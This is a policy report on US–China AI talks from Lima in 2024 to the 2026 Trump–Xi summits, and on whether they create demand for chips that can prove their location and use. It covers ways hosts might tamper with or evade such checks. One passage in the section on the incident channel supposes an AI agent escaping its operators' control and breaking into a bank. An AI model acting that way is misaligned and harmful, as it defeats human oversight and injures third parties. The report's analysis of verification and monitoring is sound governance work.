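# US–China AI talks and the demand for AI chips that can verify an agreement

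## What chip-level verification is and how talks could create demand for it

Chip-level verification means using features in an AI chip, or attached to one, to show another party where the chip is or what its owner has used it for. Researchers propose it as a way for the United States and China to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI, much as countries have used seismometers and on-site inspectors to verify nuclear treaties. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, built the features available in 2026 so that customers could manage large stocks of hardware, and has since used them against smuggling. It is unclear whether diplomacy gives anyone a reason to build hardware for verifying an agreement, and whether Beijing would accept equipment that serves US export policy.

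### AI chips and the controls on them

An AI chip (also called an accelerator or a GPU) is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Developers use large fleets of them to do research, train models and run the finished models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures these fleets in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip, in its dataset *AI Chip Users* (2026). The computing power the chips supply is called compute. Regulators are interested in it because, unlike data or algorithms, it is hard to hide and easy to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

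By a rough calculation, one H100 would need more than 300 years to reach the European threshold, even at its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them running together at full speed would need about twelve days. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known data center now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI puts the cost of a flagship chip in 2022 at $34,000.

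The US controls began on October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The bureau cited China's use of such chips in weapons, military planning and surveillance. Export enforcement, the exporting state's effort to keep controlled chips from forbidden buyers or uses, proved harder than writing the rules. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US policy institute IAPS, pointed out that officials had no reliable way to learn where exported chips had ended up.

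### Reporting location, reporting use, blocking use

Location verification checks that a chip is in or near the place where it is supposed to be, typically by timing the chip's reply to a distant server. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, and a product with a similar purpose already exists. In December 2025 Nvidia described a monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, as optional software that customers would install themselves and that could read data from a chip but not change anything on it. Nvidia added that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it will require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US audits.

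The tool covers just over 100,000 data-center GPUs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the tool covers about 0.5% of them.

Attestation is a cryptographically signed report from a chip about its identity, software or workload. Existing products already attest to identity and software. According to Nvidia, a program on the host computer collects measurements of the GPU's state, and a certificate on the device signs them. The program sends the result to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares it with reference values produced when Nvidia built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. This works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on older Hopper chips such as the H100.

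Passing the check shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered, but not whether the owner used it to train a banned model or run a chatbot. Data on power draw and chip activity can help identify the use. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to fool them. Producing a signed record of a whole training run that is good enough for a regulator still requires research.

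Chips that can block unapproved use are further off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that workload approval, in which a chip runs a job only if a verifier has approved it beforehand, would take two to five years. Another design, which Ansari takes from the research organization RAND, would cut a chip to 1 percent of its performance when its license expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes the most far-reaching proposal, which is to seal a second "guarantee processor" into a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, where it could confirm how the chip had been used and enforce rules on future use. The paper acknowledges that early versions may have to compromise on security, and according to Ansari, nobody has yet fabricated this design or tested it against physical attack. For on-chip mechanisms in general,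 Ansari relies on an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips in the field have them.

### Catching smugglers and checking a treaty partner

The same feature can be used to enforce export controls or verify a treaty, but the two uses differ in five ways. In the table, the host is the state whose equipment is checked, and the inspector is the state that checks it.

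| | Export enforcement | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the check | Buyers of controlled chips, mostly companies | A government, and the labs and data centers on its territory |
| Consent of the host | Unnecessary for a condition of sale | The basis of the whole arrangement |
| Keys and servers | With the chip maker or the exporting state | Beyond the sole control of either side |
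| Duty | One-way | Mutual |
| What needs proof | A given chip is where its buyer declared it | No chip, declared or hidden, is breaking the agreement |

A government can cheat far more effectively than a reseller. A company trying to evade the rules will mostly attack software, by altering firmware or exploiting a flaw in a license check, whereas a state can take a chip apart in a specialized laboratory. Ansari argues that such attacks do not scale to thousands of chips, so devices that show traces of tampering when inspected later could be enough for a treaty. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing is a greater danger, because it affects an entire production run.

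Even enforcement depends on consent when it requires a site visit. In an end-use check, officials of the exporting state visit a site to confirm that a product is where the buyer declared and is used as declared. The check cannot go ahead if the host government refuses, so the Bureau of Industry and Security penalizes the buyer instead. Under its 2022 policy, if the host government fails to act for 60 days, the bureau adds the buyer to a list of unverified companies. A further 60-day process can lead to the Entity List, which restricts access to US technology. A treaty body has no similar means of pressuring a member state. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model, works by the consent of its members and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

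The keys and servers behind today's products suit enforcement, because Nvidia's certificates sign the report and Nvidia's service evaluates it. Nvidia has published the code of the program that gathers the data, so a customer can see what leaves the building. But a Chinese inspector at an American data center would still have to trust an American company for the result. A Chinese host would worry instead about what else the device might do.

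Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take both worries seriously, and recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design a device together and make each other justify every choice. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own security processor, with every output passing through both, and the device would lock if their results differ. Manufacturing would also need monitoring, and they suggest exhaustively testing one finished device in a thousand. If a saboteur slips *n* doctored devices into the output, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is 1 − 0.999^*n*, or 63 percent for a thousand devices.

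A treaty that bound both countries would change which chips carry the feature. Nvidia's new requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. That scope suits catching smugglers, but a treaty between equals would have to cover American neoclouds too. It would also have to cover chips that no American company makes, and an Nvidia tool would not work on those. Huawei's Ascend line accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

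The two jobs differ most in their burden of proof. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the treaty verifier's work into three tasks: making sure that monitored facilities obey the rules, directing every new chip to a monitored facility, and finding undeclared chips. On-chip features help mainly with the first task, somewhat with the second, and almost not at all with the third, since an undeclared chip can stay offline. The third task is also the first to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore lists hardware mechanisms alongside software audit trails and whistleblower protection.

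*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that location reporting introduced for export controls could eventually support international agreements. Aarne and Petrie are doubtful about commercial designs generally, because chip makers race to release products, buyers cannot judge security well, and the security parts are often hard to separate from the rest of a proprietary chip. Both views can be right, but about different components. Timing a signal works the same way whoever owns the server, so that method could carry over to an agreement. The keys, the servers and the factory would need new arrangements that are as much political as technical.

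### From talks to hardware

Political scientists call an event that changes what politicians will consider a "focusing event." In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland applies the term to sudden calamities, such as earthquakes and oil spills, that draw attention to a problem and often bring demands for a solution. In a later paper, Birkland (2018) argues that John Kingdon's original account of focusing events was too broad, and that the literature has largely settled on sudden, unpredictable events. A summit is planned and harms nobody, so it is a focusing event only in Kingdon's broader sense, and there is less reason to expect it to change budgets or laws by itself.

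Talks could still lead to verification hardware by three routes, the most direct being that negotiators ask for it. That requires a commitment specific enough to check, so *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. The difficulty is timing, because on the estimate Ansari uses, a new on-chip device ordered on the day of signing would take five and a half to eight years to reach enough data centers. Until then, the parties would have to rely on inspectors, power meters and whatever existing chips can do.

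Legislatures can act sooner, by mandating a feature or funding its development. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The act would require "chip security mechanisms", such as periodic location checks, on advanced AI chips before export. In the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Representative Bill Foster described a bipartisan bill in both chambers that would require chips to prove their location and would commission a study of further mechanisms. Foster wants smuggled chips to stop working altogether. These proposals are a response to smuggling, but such a mandate could put verification features into millions of chips without any request from diplomats. Public research funding is less tied to export policy. For example, ARIA, a British government research agency,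 commissioned Aarne and Petrie's study of devices that rival states could both trust.

The third route is for companies to anticipate an agreement. They might produce verification-ready hardware, meaning chips or servers built so that such checks can be switched on later if an agreement calls for them. Small firms have started. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that repeats portions of a computation to confirm what the chips did, and a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the failures too. The racks already exist, though these firms hope to supply the equipment, which may affect their confidence that verification is possible. Among the large chip makers, the visible case of anticipation is aimed at Washington. *Nvidia export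 compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia announced its location requirement shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress.

Enforcement and diplomacy can produce similar-looking hardware, so a new chip feature alone is weak evidence that talks caused it. Four questions help tell the two causes apart.

1. **What was promised or proposed?** A joint statement of principle, a bill and a signed limit on compute bind their makers to very different degrees.
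2. **Could a chip check it?** A promise to develop AI responsibly gives a chip nothing to measure. A promise that a certain data center will run models and never train them might.
3. **Did any government, company or funder ask or pay for hardware as a result?** The words "as a result" matter here. A purchase or mandate that was already under way, or that had smuggling as its stated purpose, does not count as demand from talks.
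4. **Would the other side have reason to trust the device?** The answer turns on who designed it, who holds its keys, and whether the state asking for the check would submit its own chips to the same one.

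## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear launch decisions

On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had made that statement together. The statement offers little evidence of demand for chip-level verification. Nuclear agreements between rivals have often come with inspectors, but this one did not, and a chip could contribute almost nothing to checking it.

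### From Woodside to Lima

The United States had made its half of the promise two years earlier, when the Biden administration pledged in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, Washington included the pledge in a February 2023 declaration on military AI but had removed it by November so that it would not deter other states from endorsing the rest.

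Press reports before the Biden–Xi summit at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, predicted a joint pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, but on AI the two leaders agreed only to hold talks. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which is about addressing the risks of advanced systems through government talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) also records the plan for talks, along with Xi's complaint that US export controls hurt China's legitimate interests. Lawfare suggests that the earlier American pledge may have made a joint one less attractive to Beijing, because Washington had nothing left to concede and people tend to value a proposal less when an adversary makes it.

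The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and lasted seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

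The official lists of participants complicate this account a little, because the Chinese team included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The two teams differed more in who led them. The head of the foreign ministry's North American department chaired the Chinese side, according to the Chinese readout translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, while a National Security Council technology director and a State Department technology envoy led the Americans. Neither list includes a defense ministry, which is odd for a meeting that MacCarthy and Schonander describe as focused on military AI.

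The Geneva talks produced no nuclear pledge. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council official who had co-led the US team, said in June that China did not accept the American position on keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions. Chhabra also said the talks were not the place to negotiate US technology controls, which the Chinese delegation had protested against in Geneva.

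Six months later Beijing agreed to the sentence on nuclear launch decisions, and neither government has explained why. When reporters in Lima asked whether China's position had changed, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one, and left them to "fill in the gaps" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) adds that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to differ publicly with Moscow to some extent.

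### Two governments, several texts

The presidents signed nothing, so their statement exists in the accounts that each government published of the meeting, and these differ. The fullest American version is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's main readout, which appears beside it in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, covers AI in much less detail. A day after the meeting, the Chinese Foreign Ministry issued a second text, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which nearly matches the American wording.

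| What the two presidents endorsed | US readout | Main Chinese readout | Second Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Addressing the risks of AI systems and making AI safer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |

The omissions probably reflect Beijing's choice of emphasis more than any disagreement, since the second text lists all four points among the "common understandings" reached in Lima.

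In all three texts, the clause on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, but the surrounding paragraph connects it to AI. In the Chinese original of the main readout, by the Xinhua reporters Han and Yang, the clause ends a sentence about AI governance. Only Xinhua's two-paragraph English item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), makes the link explicit, with the words "human control, instead of AI."

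The difference in wording could matter in practice. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand, which can launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated. A similar system that followed fixed rules and contained no trained model would plainly breach the promise as the White House worded it, but a lawyer could argue that Xinhua's version did not cover it.

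Each side has therefore committed to little more than keeping a human in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of the texts defines "control" or "decision", or provides for reports, inspections or penalties. The statement also did not bind Biden's successor. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance that it would carry the understanding forward.

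MacCarthy and Schonander go further, arguing that the two governments negotiated the timing and context of the announcement but not adherence to the policy. In their view, each had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. That fits the United States, whose policy dated from 2022, but is harder to confirm for China. Just before the Geneva talks, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security noted that China's military had made no such pledge (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*), and according to Chhabra, Beijing declined to make one at the talks. China may have held the policy privately all along and objected only to announcing it, or it may have changed its mind. A year of bargaining over the wording is consistent with either.

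If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, there is also less reason to check compliance. Inspection is most valuable when one side's violation would release the other from a burdensome obligation. If the United States learned that China had automated part of its launch system, it would be alarmed but would presumably still want its own officers in charge.

### What an inspector would have to see

The promise applies to nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, describes NC3 as a set of connected systems for watching for threats, planning, deciding, managing forces and carrying out orders. Militaries deliberately keep these systems isolated and opaque. An inspector would have to trace every route a launch order could take and confirm that each passes through a person with the power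 to refuse. The inspector would also need some assurance that nobody would reconfigure the system in a crisis.

Very little of this requires much compute. Suppose a military trained a model with 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to judge whether a radar track is an incoming missile. One judgment takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^8 operations. An ordinary server processor that does 10^12 operations a second would finish in a fifth of a millisecond. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each example, so ten billion examples would require 6 × 10^18 operations. One H100 at peak speed could do that in an hour and 40 minutes, and a hundred ordinary processors could do it in about 17 hours. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is more than a million times higher. Ten billion examples is also probably more than a military would have, since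 RSIS points out that there is little data on which to train models for nuclear command.

A training record would therefore be useless unless it covered practically every computer in the country. A military might instead adapt a large commercial model, whose training would be easier to see. But the record would show only that someone had trained a general-purpose model, not that anyone had later decided to connect a copy to a launch system.

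An inspector would learn even less from a chip's location. A chip on an isolated military network cannot respond to a timing signal from outside, and if it could, it would reveal the locations of the host's command posts to its rival. Even if an inspector knew that a chip was in a command bunker, they would not know whether it was recommending targets or drawing up the duty roster.

Attestation comes closest to being useful, because it can show which program a computer is running. But the inspector would have to read that program and get the same kind of report from every computer on every route to a launch. The hardest part would still be establishing whether the officer is in control, because that depends on time, training and authority, which a chip does not measure. An officer with three minutes to decide might approve whatever the machine recommends. RSIS warns about this tendency because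 a model's advice can look more objective than a colleague's, especially under pressure.

Both sides would also distrust a device placed in a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. The nuclear powers are reluctant to disclose anything about NC3, and would be even less willing to let a rival's hardware into it. The joint design that Aarne and Petrie propose for data centers, which locks when the two sides' security processors disagree, would be unacceptable in equipment that has to work during a war.

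The information governments can realistically exchange is about doctrine and procedure. The Washington Times listed a shared ranking of military AI risks and an exchange on how each side tests its systems among the American aims for the talks. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming human control and to voluntarily tell relevant forums how they implement them. A state caught making a false declaration would be embarrassed, but these arrangements provide no way to detect one.

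### Did anyone ask for hardware?

No official, bill, budget line or company is known to have cited the Lima statement as a reason for putting verification features in chips. The diplomatic record is fairly clear. The American, Chinese and UN texts do not mention such features, and when chips came up at Sullivan's briefing, the subject was export controls, which he defended as a separate matter of national security. The evidence from budgets is less certain because a small research program could escape notice.

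The most telling case is a paper from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory whose Cooperative Monitoring Center would be an obvious home for verification work. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) treat the Lima statement as the main achievement of otherwise modest talks. In their summary, they recommend building on it with a dialogue on military AI, a leaders' summit and unofficial meetings with more technical experts. The monitoring center would conduct outreach and facilitate the meetings. If people at Sandia saw no equipment to build as a result of the Lima statement, a chip company probably didn't either.

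### A first step, and the two years after it

Sullivan presented the statement only as a beginning. "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there," Sullivan told reporters in Lima, while conceding that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI. The later essay argues that the statement showed the two countries could manage a risk together while competing hard, and recalls that nuclear arms control took years to develop its verification protocols. On this view, it is unfair to fault the Lima promise because a chip cannot check it, since the promise was meant to make later agreements possible, and some of those might need checking.

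The argument is reasonable, but the obvious next steps after Lima are a definition of human control, a hotline for accidents or a wider pledge on military AI, and these require briefings and telephones rather than verification chips. Chip-level verification becomes useful when governments make commitments about large training runs or data centers, and a nuclear pledge does not make such commitments much more likely. Sullivan also expects AI to be harder to verify than missiles, because algorithms are harder to count than warheads and inspectors cannot easily determine everything an algorithm can do.

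Events only modestly supported the argument. A second round of government talks did not go ahead as planned after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Washington as lukewarm about reviving the talks and more concerned with chip controls.

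A December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution took note of the Lima affirmation and called for similar declarations. It passed with 118 votes in favor, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it and China abstained. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of entire command systems, while the presidents had spoken only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the two countries' votes were not quite a retreat from Lima. RSIS reports that Washington objected to the lack of any reference to AI's benefits for those systems.

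A vote on a broader resolution about military AI in general weakens Sullivan's case more. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one, arguing that it risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. An administration with that objection is unlikely to be planning for inspectors.

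The two governments returned to the subject in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to open a new dialogue on AI. The Lima statement may have made this easier by showing that talks on AI could produce a result. But MacCarthy and Schonander trace the turning point to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

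## The 2026 Trump–Xi summits and the Super Intelligence Dialogue

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September, and in Shenzhen in November. The meetings produced a government dialogue on AI, a plan for a channel to report incidents, and an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions. So far, only the American side has described that understanding. None of these outcomes limits the compute either country may use, and neither government is known to have asked for verification technology. Chips were in dispute all year, but the published AI outcomes do not mention them.

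### From Beijing to Washington

On May 14, during the Beijing summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. According to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), they planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead.

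Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave a more modest account on May 19, saying that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He did not mention a protocol in his short statement. Some websites describe signed AI "pacts" or "accords" from February and May 2026, but these reports are hard to reconcile with a May announcement that the two sides would start talking.

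The talks took four months to arrange. In July, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would discuss the risks of frontier models shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, in the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. Former US officials argued that the talks would give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected it to tighten its technology controls anyway (Asia Times, 2026).

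The former officials' argument poses a problem for verification, because a government that values talks for what it learns about its rival would value inspections for the same reason, and the rival would know that.

According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent met Chinese officials on the weekend before the summit and concentrated on the incident channel. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry instead described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, held during the eighth round of their trade consultations and under the same mechanism, which handles tariffs (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

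After Xi's state visit of September 23 to 25, the White House listed the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which puts AI seventh of eight. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which are almost identical. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange was promised "by November 2026" in the White House's version and "in November 2026" in Beijing's.

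They also differ over the name. Berkowitz reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and a dialogue limited to such systems would leave out almost all AI now in use. The White House uses the term for AI in general, so the disagreement is probably harmless for now. It would matter in an agreement that imposed duties, because inspectors would have to know which systems it covered.

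*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs in the summit. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two presidents. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders would use the countries' AI dialogue mechanisms to prevent "misuse and abuse" of the technology, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Trump, however, said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

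### Shenzhen, and the session due in November

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents. One purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems."

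Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI in a CNBC interview, which Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). He said variously that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might not.

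The Chinese readout, posted by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), does not mention military AI. On human control, it reports only that Xi called on both countries to prevent the security risks of AI and keep it "always under human control". The Lima statement of 2024 had a narrower subject, but both governments published it. For Shenzhen, the only source for the military understanding is one American official, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

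Even less evidence supports the claim in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails". The phrase appears neither in the Chinese readout nor in the Reuters account of Bessent's interview. BigGo Finance also reported an agreement to maintain the tariff truce, which Reuters described as unresolved. "Minimum guardrails" may be a loose description of the military understanding. On the same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

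It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue met in November. Neither government is known to have announced a session, and the Chinese readout from Shenzhen does not mention one. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the presidents' own conversation, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. The presidents' exchange lacked detail. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition, BigGo Finance reported.

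A fourth meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Its main unfinished business is the tariff cuts and the truce.

### What compliance would look like

| Outcome, and who reported it | Evidence of compliance | What a chip could add |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI (both governments) | Meetings with dates, agendas and participants | Nothing |
| Incident channel (both governments) | Named contacts, test messages, prompt alerts | Nothing at first; some support for claims made after an alert |
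| Exchange of testing practices (Bessent) | Documents and briefings | Nothing, unless testing becomes a duty |
| Protocol against misuse by non-state actors (Bessent) | Security at AI companies, screening of customers | Protection against theft, but little proof for a rival |
| Humans in major military action (Bessent) | Doctrine, exercises, command procedures | Almost nothing |
| "Minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance) | Unknown until someone defines them | Unknown |

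The incident channel is the most concrete of these, but it still lacks basic details. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what notice each side would give. Two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert. By comparison, the 1963 agreement that created the Washington–Moscow hotline specified the cable route and the teletype machines at each end.

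If an AI agent developed in one country escapes its operators' control and breaks into a bank in the other, the developer has to notice and tell its own government. Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, reach someone with authority on the other side, and send enough detail for the bank to defend itself. A company may prefer to hide the failure, and an official may fear being blamed for an attack. An agreed list of reportable incidents, a requirement that companies inform their governments, and a duty officer who answers would help with these problems, but verification chips would not. Officials do not always take such calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defense minister had declined a call from the US defense secretary.

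Silence on the channel could mean that nothing had happened or that nobody had reported it. Each side would have to compare the alerts it received with what it learned from victims, its own investigators and its intelligence agencies. This is a kind of verification, but most of the useful records are in the computers that the agent attacked.

Chip-level verification becomes relevant after the alert, when one government says that the faulty model is no longer running and the other wants proof. Attestation could show that a declared group of servers had switched to running something else, but it could not rule out a copy elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model. That server would draw roughly 10 kilowatts, a thousandth of the power at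 which satellites reliably detect a data center.

Chips are a more promising way to verify that models are tested before release, but only if the exchange of practices became an obligation to test. The hard part would then be showing that a company released the same model it tested. A chip could compute a short digital fingerprint of the model's parameters during the test and sign it. A chip in the data center serving the public would later sign a fingerprint of the model it had loaded, and an inspector would compare the two fingerprints without seeing the parameters.

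The match would not show whether the test was any good. Changing even one parameter would change the fingerprint, while the software around the model can give it new tools without changing any parameters. The two governments would therefore have to agree on which changes require a new test. Bessent described nothing that goes that far. Two governments can exchange testing methods by sending each other documents, without either having to prove that it follows them.

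The protocol against misuse, which Bessent announced in May but the September lists omit, involves hardware in another way. A company can encrypt a model so that only approved chips can decrypt it, which makes a stolen copy much less useful. This protects the company even if no foreign government monitors it, so it creates demand for secure chips but not for treaty verification. Encryption offers no protection once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Open release could well become a point of contention, because Bessent complained in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models.

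The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is hard to check for all the same reasons as the nuclear promise, and it covers many more systems. Conventional forces have thousands of them, some running on processors small enough to fit in a drone. An inspector would also need to know what counts as a "major" operation, and Bessent did not explain that.

### Chip controls and the AI talks

Neither government's published passage on AI mentions verification technology, nor do Bessent's reported remarks. China's full list of eight outcomes does not mention chips or export controls. Negotiators could have raised any of these subjects privately, but there is no public sign that they did.

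Chip controls nevertheless remained an issue alongside the talks. After the Beijing summit, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists, called the promise of the new dialogue channels uncertain and listed semiconductors among the subjects to watch. In September the governments extended their trade truce by two months. The extension appeared to defer technology restrictions, along with tariffs and rare earths, to the next round of negotiations, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

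On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. After the meeting, Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under license, because Trump had taken a "very firm line". If Xi asked for better chips, Trump evidently refused, but Bessent's remark doesn't make clear whether Trump took that line with Xi or with officials in Washington, where Bessent had disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions.

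The order of events supports the view that the two subjects can be handled separately. New controls did not stop the presidents from meeting or, according to Bessent, from reaching an understanding on military AI. But neither side had to give up much for that understanding, and Xi might have reacted differently if the Americans had asked to inspect Chinese data centers in the same week.

The trade talks and the AI talks also overlap institutionally. Bessent handles both, and the AI dialogue began inside the trade mechanism, where Chinese officials can raise chip controls as a trade issue. If the November session was held there too, the separation lies more in the wording of the documents than in how the talks are organized.

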